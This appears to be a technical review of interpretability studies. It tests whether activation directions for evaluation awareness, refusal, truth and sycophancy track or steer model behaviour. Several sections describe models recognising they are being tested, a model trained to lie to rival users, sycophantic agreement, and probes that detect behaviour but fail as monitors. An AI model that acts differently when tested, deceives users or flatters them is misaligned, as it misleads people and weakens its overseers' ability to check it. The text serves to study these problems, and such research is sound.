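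Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, derived the limit for data with many zeros. If a share p of the values is zero, their version of Spearman's coefficient can reach at most 1 − p³. The more usual version, which Heidari and colleagues used, gives tied values their average rank. When the other measure has no ties, its maximum is

ρ_max = √(1 − p³)

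For Olmo3-32B, which had the fewest zeros, p is 0.939 and the maximum correlation is about 0.41. The maximum is about 0.20 for Gemma4-31B and 0.07 for Nemotron, where only about five of 3,000 answers scored above zero. A correlation below 0.19 was therefore certain for Nemotron, and nearly certain for Gemma, whatever the activations were.

A correlation that looks small may be fairly strong relative to its maximum possible value. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which the average estimate was 0.35 and the maximum was 0.40. For Qwen3-32B, the observed correlation of 0.188 is nearly half the maximum of 0.39.

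The AUC is easier to interpret here, because its range doesn't shrink when positive cases are rare. If a share q of answers shows any awareness and the rest show none, the two statistics are related by

ρ = √(12 q (1 − q)) × (AUC − 0.5)

Almost all the scores above zero were 1, so the formula fits well. With q = 0.053 for Qwen3-32B, a correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, if the sign is as expected. That would be useful agreement, but the figure comes from the best of 64 layers, and the best random direction would have an AUC of about 0.67 by the same calculation. Random directions may do this well because MASK contains several types of prompt, which differ in their activations and in how often they lead a model to mention a test. The data are compatible with a modest relation between the evaluation direction and what the models write, but are too sparse to establish one.

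The floor effect also limits mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the judge's score. That entropy is about 0.24 nats for Olmo3-32B and 0.014 nats for Nemotron (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The reported mutual information values were below 0.04 nats.

Heidari and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as a more sensitive judge, having it rescore the Qwen and Olmo models' answers from 0 to 100 with short instructions that defined only the two ends of the scale. In the Olmo models after instruction tuning, between 57 and 67 percent of the answers now scored above zero, which removed the floor effect, but the correlation with the projection still did not exceed 0.17. However, the new scores mostly measured something other than awareness of being tested. Of 80 answers the researchers read that had scored 0 with the first judge and at least 75 with the second, only four mentioned anything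 like a test. Most contained reasoning about how to play an assigned role. After correction for chance, the two judges barely agreed on which answers showed awareness (Cohen's kappa was at most 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Averages and individual prompts

On average, the two measures moved together during training. Olmo3-7B showed signs of awareness in 0.5 percent of its answers before instruction tuning and 3.7 percent after the first stage, when the projection also separated tests from conversations more clearly. In Olmo3-32B, the rate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percent over the same stage. This agreement is weak evidence, because instruction tuning changes a great deal about a model and many unrelated measures would rise at the same time. The agreement also ended in the final stage of training, which raised Olmo3-32B's rate from 3.8 to 6.1 percent but hardly changed the direction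 or its ability to separate the prompts.

The AUC above 0.7 compares benchmark prompts with ordinary conversations, whereas the correlation below 0.19 uses only benchmark prompts. As with harmless and harmful requests, a direction can separate two groups of prompts well and still give little information about differences within one of them.

### Steering along the same direction

The projection predicted the judge's score poorly, but steering along the direction could still raise that score. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the evaluation side of the direction, and the judge scored the answers on the original scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, the average scores were between 0.03 and 0.07. At the most responsive layer and strength, they rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings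 produced empty answers. Steering towards the deployment side did not reliably lower the scores, which were already close to zero.

The size of the steps may explain how steering can work despite such a low correlation. The largest steps were at least about as long as an average activation, which probably takes the model far beyond the normal differences between prompts. A model might mention a test only when its projection passes a high threshold, with nearly all natural prompts falling well short of it. Differences among those prompts would then have almost no effect on the judge's score, but a large step could carry most of them past the threshold. Similarly, the YES-only model's log-odds varied with validity but never crossed zero.

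The random-direction controls cover the classification and the correlations but not the steering, so part of the steering effect could come from adding any vector of that size. The differences between models suggest that the judge was not simply reacting to damaged text, since Olmo3-32B showed no breakdown at the same strengths and only a small rise. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua also report that a model can be evaluation-aware without saying so and that steering still affects it. Their model was specially trained to be evaluation-aware, so the finding may not apply to ordinary models.

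### A probability in place of the judge

The natural way to avoid the floor effect is to measure how likely the model is to mention a test, even if a particular answer doesn't. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri appends "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary in the model's reasoning and multiplies the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. If the product is 0.001 for one prompt and 0.01 for another, three sampled answers will almost never reveal this tenfold difference.

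In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, this measure distinguished safety-benchmark prompts from WildChat conversations with an AUC of 0.79, using one sampled answer per prompt. Counting how often a judge found signs of awareness gave an AUC of 0.75, even with 100 answers per prompt. Computing the probability before the model had written any reasoning gave 0.74. Whether a particular answer mentioned a test explained only 0.4 percent of the variance in the score, while whether any of the prompt's 100 answers did so explained 24.9 percent. The tendency to mention a test therefore seems to depend mainly on the prompt, and whether a given answer mentions one is largely chance. A correlation based on three answers per prompt, like that of Heidari and colleagues, is subject to much of this sampling noise as well as the floor effect.

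The result depends on which sentence is used. Across prompts, the probability of "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". Aranguri has left a comparison with activation probes to later work. The comparison would be fairly easy in Qwen3-32B, because both studies include that model.

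## Other explanations for a correlation

A projection may correlate clearly with an output measure even when neither the last-layer identity nor a direction fitted to the output explains the correlation. Several causal structures would produce such a correlation, so it does not by itself show that the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour. In the diagrams below, which take refusal as the example, an arrow means "influences".

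| Explanation | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The direction drives the output | prompt → projection → refusal | Later layers use the component along the direction to raise the logits of refusal openers |
| A feature of the prompt drives both | projection ← prompt feature → refusal | The name of a weapon raises the projection, and raises the probability of refusal by a separate route |
| The direction encodes a broader property | projection ← disagreement of any kind, including refusal | The projection is also high when the model corrects a user's spelling |
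| Earlier output feeds back | projection ← earlier answer → next answer | The model refused two turns ago, and the refusal is now part of the text |

More than one of these explanations can hold at once, but reverse causation is impossible within a single run of the model. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation in layer 12 can't depend on the probabilities that the same run computes after layer 32. If the activation is read at the last token of the prompt, the output can't have caused the projection.

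The prompt fully determines both the projection and the refusal score, so the two always have a common cause. A correlation between them therefore doesn't show whether the prompt influences the output through the direction, since later layers can also use the rest of the activation and information from other tokens.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an activation may predict refusal accurately because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activation and refusal. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose steps are associations (does A go with B?), interventions (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this prompt, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for one step does not establish the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50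 papers, roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported, partly because verbs such as "encodes" sound causal to some readers.

A correlation between an internal pattern and a behaviour doesn't show whether the pattern increases or decreases the behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models that process sequences of brackets, in which a hierarchical attention pattern was correlated with following a rule based on nesting. When the experimenters prevented the pattern, the models could follow the rule more.

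### Pooling two kinds of prompt

Mixing two kinds of prompt is the easiest way to get a correlation from a common cause. Take equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, and measure the projection and the refusal score in units of their standard deviation within each group. Suppose both measures average −1.5 for the harmless requests and +1.5 for the harmful ones, and are unrelated within each group. Then

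covariance = 0 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

variance of each measure = 1 + 1.5² = 3.25

pooled correlation = 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69

The projection accounts for nearly half of the variance in the refusal score, but it does not help predict which of two harmful requests the model is more likely to refuse.

This is a special case of a formula that Almeida-de-Macedo, Ransom and colleagues (2013), in *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, applied to gene activity. For two groups with means three standard deviations apart, a share λ of the prompts in one group and a correlation c within each, it becomes

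r = (c + 9λ(1 − λ)) / (1 + 9λ(1 − λ))

If only a tenth of the requests are harmful, the pooled correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.45, although the model has not changed. If the groups are equal in size and the correlation within each is −0.5, the pooled correlation is still +0.54.

Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than psychologists assume, and most likely when people draw conclusions about subgroups or individuals from data on a whole population.

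The lack of correlation within the groups is some evidence that the projection is not the sole, linear cause of the difference between them. If it were, a rise of three standard deviations in the projection would produce a rise of three in the output measure. Prompts within each group should then follow the same slope, but they don't. The data could still fit a threshold effect, where the output changes only when the projection crosses some point between the two groups.

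### Wagers after paper and realized losses

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), a study of gambling, reports a correlation that almost disappeared once the analysis took account of the prompts. The study concerns the realization effect, a pattern in how people take risks after a gain or loss. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still own, and less after a realized loss, when the money has changed hands. The usual explanation is that people keep a mental account for each venture, and another bet offers a chance to break even only while that account is open.

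In about 54,000 answers from 25 language models, larger realized losses led to higher wagers, the opposite of what researchers have found in people. Walsh and Barkett then looked in the activations of Gemma 3 4B for realization status, which is whether an outcome is still open or settled. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in this status and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 18.

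The direction did distinguish the two. The settled version had the higher projection in 91 percent of 756 new pairs, and in 93 percent of 28 pairs that a different model had written. It had the higher projection in 81 percent of the 324 casino and finance pairs that asked for a decision.

The output measures were a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a preference for risk from 1 to 5, both numbers the model wrote rather than probabilities. Walsh and Barkett related these measures to the projection in three ways.

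| | Change per standard deviation of projection | Same, with controls | Correlation of differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager | +84.44 francs (p < 0.00001) | +5.21 francs (p = 0.776) | 0.072 |
| Risk preference | +0.136 (p = 0.021) | +0.134 (p = 0.053) | 0.001 |

The controls were the prompt's version (open or settled), domain, source and amount, and whether it described a gain or a loss. Together they account for nearly all of the correlation between projections and wagers. For example, prompts about large sums might have both higher projections and higher wagers without one causing the other.

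For the last column, Walsh and Barkett subtracted the open version's values from the settled version's in each pair to cancel out whatever the two versions share. If all 324 pairs gave usable answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.072 runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, which is consistent with at most a weak relation.

The result for risk preference is less clear. The controls barely changed the coefficient, although the p-value crossed 0.05. The correlation of 0.001 within pairs is better evidence against a link.

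Both analyses would also miss an effect that a causal direction might produce, one that is the same size in every pair. Suppose that settling the account raised the projection by the same amount and the wager by 50 francs in every pair. The differences would not vary, so they could not correlate, and controlling for the prompt version would remove the whole effect. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a graded relation than against a constant shift. But a constant shift also looks unlikely, because adding the direction to the activations left the median wager unchanged at every strength.

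### When two properties always coincide

Statistical controls work only if the properties vary separately, and in some datasets they never do. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to show what happens in such cases. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using code letters that change on every trial.

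On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained there to predict the truth is therefore the same probe as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, a situation that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so for any such probe

AUC for the truth + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe from ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. (It also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two properties may not explain the whole improvement.)

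On ally trials, both probes would agree with the model's answers, so no correlation computed on those trials could distinguish them. On rival trials, the first probe still agrees with the answers, but the second gives the opposite result. This is a serious problem for the plan to validate a geometric measure where the output is trustworthy and then rely on it where the output is not.

The labels also do not determine which property a probe will follow. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in these models probes from ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one version of the system prompt with a probe carried over from another. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

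A probe that succeeds in this game may only detect a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore added trials in which Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying.

### Prompts that look like tests

Aliasing also arises by accident. Test questions usually have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, while real users write freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated layout from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark questions and adding test questions in conversational form. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes at layer 24 classified as tests.

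| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Users' requests | Users' requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe evidently learned the layout, so its score would correlate with the many outputs that depend on layout. For example, adding answer options alone almost eliminated refusals on the hazardous-knowledge questions that Epifantsev and colleagues used. A researcher could easily mistake such a correlation for evidence that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

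The second probe did much better, but all its conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, and Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources used in training. It may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from rather than the prompt's purpose.

A direction that tracks the situation can predict behaviour well when situation and behaviour are correlated. One way to check for this is to hold the prompt constant and compare answers in which the model lies with answers in which it doesn't. This requires reading activations inside the answer, or an intervention, because the activation at the last token of the prompt is the same however much the sampled answers vary. Jayabahu ran into this limit when trying to separate the wording of an instruction to deceive from the deception it produced.

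### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the reply is sycophantic if the model can get the right answer on its own, but the same reply to a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. Activations would project strongly onto a general agreement direction in both cases, so whether it looks like a sycophancy direction depends on whether the prompts include correct claims as well as incorrect ones.

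Suppose the user is wrong in 100 conversations, the model agrees in 50 of them, and a projection follows agreement perfectly. The projection then has a correlation of 1 with sycophancy. Now add 100 conversations in which the user is right and the model always agrees. The projection is high in 150 conversations, but only 50 of these are sycophantic, so the correlation drops to 0.33.

Directions from early layers seem to be general rather than specific to one behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, using questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30. A third direction, for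 flattering the user, had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. A sycophancy direction taken from layer 8 would therefore also capture genuine agreement, while one from layer 25 would be more specific.

However, the later direction may not represent sycophancy. A direction for false statements could separate the two kinds of agreement just as well, because they differ by definition in whether the statement is correct, and Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activations at the end of the sentence, after the response.

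Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found signs of such an overlap. Pandey derived one direction from prompts in which a user held a wrong or a right opinion about a trivia question, and the other from true and false statements without any user. Within individual attention heads, the two directions had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81. The direction for agreement on matters of opinion, where no answer is correct, was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14).

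Pandey's sycophancy direction separates prompts by whether the user is wrong rather than whether the model gives in, so its projection could be high even when the model politely corrects the user. The behaviour can also decrease while the signal remains. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell to about a tenth, but the attention heads shared by the two tasks persisted.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about both sides of each opinion topic. When playing a friend in a casual chat, the model agreed about 93 percent of the time on seven topics, whichever side the user took. Asking about only one side would have been misleading, because the model agreed in 90 percent of trials that books are better than movies, which looks sycophantic, but mostly disagreed that movies are better than books.

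Buchan subtracted the mean activations for agreement from those for disagreement at layer 8. The resulting direction lay almost equally in the parts of the space occupied by sycophantic agreement and by agreement with facts, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so it tracks agreement in general. The usual subtraction did not separate the two parts even though they were distinct, with a similarity of 0.15 compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations.

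### Feedback over a conversation

Reverse causation is possible once the model has started writing, because an opening such as "I'm sorry" can affect every later activation. A projection averaged over the whole answer, such as the one on the Assistant Axis, may therefore partly reflect what the model has already done. The average is still suitable for classifying finished answers, but it is misleading as evidence of what led to them.

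The same loop also runs from one turn to the next, and the topic has an influence too. Lu and colleagues gave the simulated user a backstory and a topic at the start, and both kept shaping the conversation as the projection drifted. Any output measure that also changes gradually in therapy-like conversations, such as the share of emotional words, would correlate with the projection over the turns.

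Neuroscientists know this problem from long recordings. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* explains that slow drift, for example from electrodes moving in the brain, can make completely unrelated signals appear significantly correlated, because standard tests treat all samples as independent. For a rough idea of the size of the error, suppose that both measures have a correlation of 0.9 between successive turns. A hundred turns then carry about as much information as ten independent ones:

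100 × (1 − 0.9²) / (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 10

When projections and outputs both drift over a conversation, the standard error of a correlation near zero can be about 0.3 instead of 0.1. A researcher could check for this by pairing the projections from one conversation with the outputs from another on the same topic. If these mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the real ones, drift explains the result. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* recommends a permutation test for this problem in brain recordings, but warns that establishing what a signal represents is harder than showing that it varies with behaviour.

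### What each safeguard removes and leaves

Matched pairs cancel out what the two prompts share but keep everything the experimenter changed, including side effects of the wording. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that their direction may track a broad contrast between open and closed situations rather than the specific status of a gain or loss.

The way a researcher splits paired examples between training and test sets can also distort a probe's accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect conflicts between a text and a model's knowledge, using two versions of each example. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. The test item was nearly a copy of a training item that had the opposite label. Keeping both versions in the same set raised accuracy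 to 0.56.

Testing a probe on held-out templates shows whether its direction depends on particular wording. In Jayabahu's task with an inferred bit, a probe trained on two templates had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two others from layer 28 onwards. The probe could still be detecting something all the templates share, such as the kind of comparison they required.

The choice of template can matter more than the choice of model. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the task identical. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different combinations. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated tests from real requests ranged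 from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the combination. Most studies use one combination, but Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine, even on generous assumptions.

Partial correlation removes the linear influence of variables that the researcher has measured. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure, which is to predict each of the two measures from the control variables by linear regression, subtract the predictions, and correlate what is left. In the pooling example, controlling for the group reduces the correlation from 0.69 to exactly zero.

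Unmeasured variables remain, and so does part of any variable that the researcher measured badly. Suppose that the harmfulness of a request is the only reason why a projection and a refusal score correlate at 0.5, and that each has a correlation of 0.71 with true harmfulness. If 30 percent of the variance in the harmfulness ratings is noise, the correlation of each measure with the ratings is 0.59, and the partial correlation is

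(0.5 − 0.59²) / (1 − 0.59²) ≈ 0.23

instead of zero. With 1,000 prompts, this would look like firm evidence of a direct link. Collecting more prompts only makes the false result more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the rate of such false positives can approach 100 percent in large samples with moderately reliable measures. The opposite error is also possible. If harmfulness affects refusal through the direction, controlling for harmfulness can remove a genuine effect.

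Random-direction baselines control for chance and for choosing the best layer. Noël used a stricter version that keeps the original prompts and method but randomly swaps the labels within each pair before averaging. For four published scores on evaluation awareness, each with two prompt formats, the directions from swapped labels reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published value. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, some of them for refusal, only three directions from the true labels beat this baseline by two standard deviations.

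A direction may outperform random directions only because it tracks an irrelevant feature of the prompts, so this comparison would not rule out a confounder. A classifier that used only the frequency of each word separated the tests from the real requests with an AUC of 0.993. It separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well, and prompt length alone did so with an AUC of 0.80. A direction that tracked only prompt length could therefore easily outperform random directions on a refusal dataset.

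---

I left out the three negative results by Fomin, David and LeVi because I saw no confirmation that the abstract may be cited. The researcher asked you to confirm this after the tool refused the paper's full text as "not to be used". If you approve the citation, the passage belongs at the end of "Prompts that look like tests".

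## What intervening on the activations adds

Statistical controls can't rule out every confounder, but an experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the activation while the model runs. Any change in the output must then come from the change in the activation. However, the altered run may not resemble anything that normally happens in the model.

### Steering, ablation and patching

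Steering adds a multiple of a direction v̂ to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv̂

Adding αv̂ to the activations at a layer raises their projection onto v̂ by α and leaves the components orthogonal to v̂ unchanged. If the log-odds also change, the direction can influence the output from that layer.

Ablation removes the component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Ablating a direction sets the activations' projection onto it to zero for every prompt. If the behaviour weakens, the output depended on the component along that direction. But zero isn't always a neutral value. If ordinary prompts have projections between 20 and 30, ablation moves all of them far outside that range, and the disruption may have little to do with the behaviour. Setting the projection to its average over ordinary prompts is often a fairer test.

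Patching takes the new value from a second run of the model. Researchers often replace a whole activation, or the whole output of an attention head, but a test of a geometric measure should replace only the projection. With h₁ from the first prompt and h₂ from the second,

h₁′ = h₁ + (h₂ · v̂ − h₁ · v̂)v̂

If the output moves towards the one for the second prompt, part of the difference between the prompts passes through the projection.

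With h = (3, 1) and v̂ = (1, 0), steering at α = 2 gives (5, 1), ablation gives (0, 1), and patching from a run with the activation (4, 7) gives (4, 1).

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. A large enough step along a direction the model never uses might still disturb the later layers and change the output. Ablating a direction the model does use might change nothing, because other components carry the same information.

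### How much of an effect passes through a projection

Suppose a user asks whether a false claim is true, and the log-odds of Yes against No are −3. When the user adds that they have believed the claim all their life, the log-odds rise to +2, so the total effect is 5. The experimenter then reruns the original prompt, setting only the projection on an agreement direction to the value it had with the longer prompt. This raises the log-odds from −3 to −2, so the change in projection accounts for 1 of the 5 units. The other 4 depend on other parts of the activation or on other tokens.

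The reverse test can give a different share, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. It starts from the longer prompt and sets the projection back to its original value. If the log-odds fall from 2 to 1, both tests agree on 1 unit. If they fall to −1, the reverse test gives 3 units. The difference is the interaction. Writing Y(prompt, projection) for the log-odds,

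interaction = Y(new, new) − Y(old, new) − Y(new, old) + Y(old, old)

= 2 − (−2) − (−1) + (−3) = 2

In this second case, changing the projection alone produces 1 unit of the effect, changing everything else alone produces 2, and the remaining 2 appear only when both change. The projection's share is 20 percent if we change only the projection, and 60 percent if we change everything else and measure how much of the full effect is missing. Both figures are correct, but only the second counts the 2 units that require both changes.

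Interactions arise because the later layers are nonlinear. For example, a later layer might respond to the agreement direction only if another part of the activation indicates that the user has stated an opinion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the relevant range, and that its upper limit shrinks as the two prompts' activations get closer.

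To measure how much this matters, they ranked attention heads, rather than directions, under both versions of the test for each task. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word, but only about 0.51 on two tasks with larger differences between prompts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the correlation on one of these tasks was 0.10. Closely matched prompts therefore make the evidence about mediation much clearer, although they may also produce a smaller effect to explain.

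The choice of output measure can also create an interaction. In the example without interaction, the log-odds of −3, −2, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.05, 0.12, 0.73 and 0.88 if Yes and No are the only possible answers. The projection accounts for 20 percent of the total effect in both tests when measured in log-odds, but 9 percent in the forward test and 18 percent in the reverse test when measured in probability.

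### Steering strength and in-context examples

The most orderly results on steering come from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer Yes or No to whether it would make certain statements. The statements covered five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The answer that matched the persona was Yes for half of each persona's 1,000 statements and No for the other half, so a general shift towards Yes could not be mistaken for the persona. The output measure was the probability of the matching answer.

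There were two ways to push the model towards a persona. The researchers could put up to 128 examples of matching answers in the prompt, or they could steer with a difference in means. They describe both in terms of Bayes' rule, which adds up in logarithms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

On this account, steering changes the model's prior belief that the persona applies, and each example adds evidence. With m for steering strength and N for the number of examples, the formula becomes

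log-odds = a·m + b + γNᵏ

The constant b represents the model's initial tendency. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

With the invented values a = 1.5, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the log-odds reach zero at 64 examples without steering, since 0.5 × √64 = 4. A steering strength of 1 lowers this to 25 examples, and a strength of 2 lowers it to 4. A small change in the steering strength or the number of examples can therefore flip the model's usual answer if the log-odds are already close to zero.

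Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average probabilities and predicted the probabilities at steering strengths they had left out. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. This correlation doesn't show how closely a geometric measure follows the output, because it compares fitted curves with output probabilities and involves no projections. A high correlation is also fairly easy to reach when S-shaped curves run from near 0 to near 1 and averaging has removed the differences between statements. In a more demanding test, the formula predicted the number of examples at which the persona takes over, with a correlation of 0.97.

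The data show that the two effects add in log-odds, but this does not establish that the model performs Bayesian inference, because any process in which steering and examples each contribute a separate amount to the logits would fit the same formula. Additivity also does not show whether the examples work through the steering direction. The effects would add if the examples raised the projection onto that direction and the log-odds rose linearly with it, but they would also add if the examples used a separate route. Patching the projection from a run with 64 examples into a run with none could distinguish these cases.

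Directions computed from prompts with several examples steered the model less than directions from a single question, even at the same length. This secondary result suggests that the connection is not simple. If examples only pushed the activation further along the persona direction, one would expect those prompts to give at least as good a direction.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) clarifies what a fixed direction leaves out. An instruction's effect on an answer's activations can always be written as an intervention, by subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it. This difference depends on the instruction, the original prompt and every token of the answer so far, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector each time. The paper also separates the effect accumulated up to a layer from that layer's own contribution. For example, a large difference in projection at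 layer 20 might have arisen at layer 8 and persisted in the residual stream.

The additive pattern held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers. It had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, which may have lacked a suitable direction or had one that the method failed to find.

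### Refusal and the choice of direction

Refusal is the best-known example of steering. Researchers usually compute candidate directions at many layers and tokens and, as Wang and colleagues do, keep the one whose removal lowers the refusal score the most. When that direction also affects the refusal score on similar prompts, this is partly because researchers selected it for that effect. A judge's assessment of complete answers to new prompts is a more independent check.

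Newer work also finds more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B-it, where typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Steering towards any of them still had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the chosen strength, it refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones. The style of refusal differed, however. Some directions led to remarks about the model not being human, for example, and others to warnings about illegality.

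Steering along one of these directions doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to refuse, because ten others would have passed the same test. Steering at this strength also makes the model refuse nearly everything, which removes the distinction that a geometric measure is supposed to track.

Ablation separates the directions better. Removing the direction for safety refusals only partly removed other kinds of non-compliance, which suggests that these depend on additional components. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a small number of active features. An analysis using them found some features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few. The shared features could explain why directions that are far from parallel have such similar effects.

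### Detection without control

Galeone and colleagues found both a success and a failure in controlling Gemma 2-2B-it. The success was the JSON direction, which detects the code fence and also removes it. The switch was abrupt, since every answer had a code fence below a strength of 2.5 and none did above 3.5, or about 0.6 percent of the activation's length.

The model usually made up an answer to questions about invented entities such as Norlandia, even though a linear probe distinguished these from questions about real entities with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The detection direction built from cautious and confident openers had a cosine of 0.12 with a control direction built from refusal openers minus compliant ones.

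At layer 25, invented and real entities differed by 49.8 units along the detection direction, about seven times the average gap along random directions. But removing this component hardly changed the output. The most probable next token after the Norlandia question was still "Nor", the beginning of the name, with about the same probability. A monitor on this direction would have detected invented entities perfectly but been almost no help in predicting whether the model would refuse.

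Steering with the difference in means backfired, but steering with the detection direction from the unembedding rows reduced made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent and caused no refusals on 50 real questions. Made-up answers are therefore much easier to detect than to prevent, though steering can prevent some of them.

The cosine of 0.12 is hard to interpret because the two directions share some tokens. Both add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while one adds the row for "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the rows had the same length and were at right angles to each other, these shared tokens alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The overlap might also explain why the cosine was almost identical before and after instruction tuning, and stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four instruction-tuned models tested.

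Galeone and colleagues also show that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. A detection direction computed from activations was nearly orthogonal to the control direction even for JSON formatting, which was easy to steer. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity although its cosine was only 0.20, so the refusals must have come from some mechanism that these directions do not capture.

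The researchers tried to close the gap by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. It is unclear whether the rotation caused the increase. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80 and 90 percent, and the larger test did not include the unrotated direction.

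### A failure signal in medical answers

A second case gives less clear evidence of detection but tests control more thoroughly. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. Liu calls a wrong answer overthinking if the model got the same question right in at least six of ten sampled attempts, and looked for an activation direction that distinguishes these errors from others.

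The probe was 71.6 percent accurate, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common class, and its AUC was 0.67. So the signal was reliable but weak. Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 versions of steering, varying the direction, layer, strength and number of dimensions. None of the targeted versions reliably improved the accuracy of the written answers to 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

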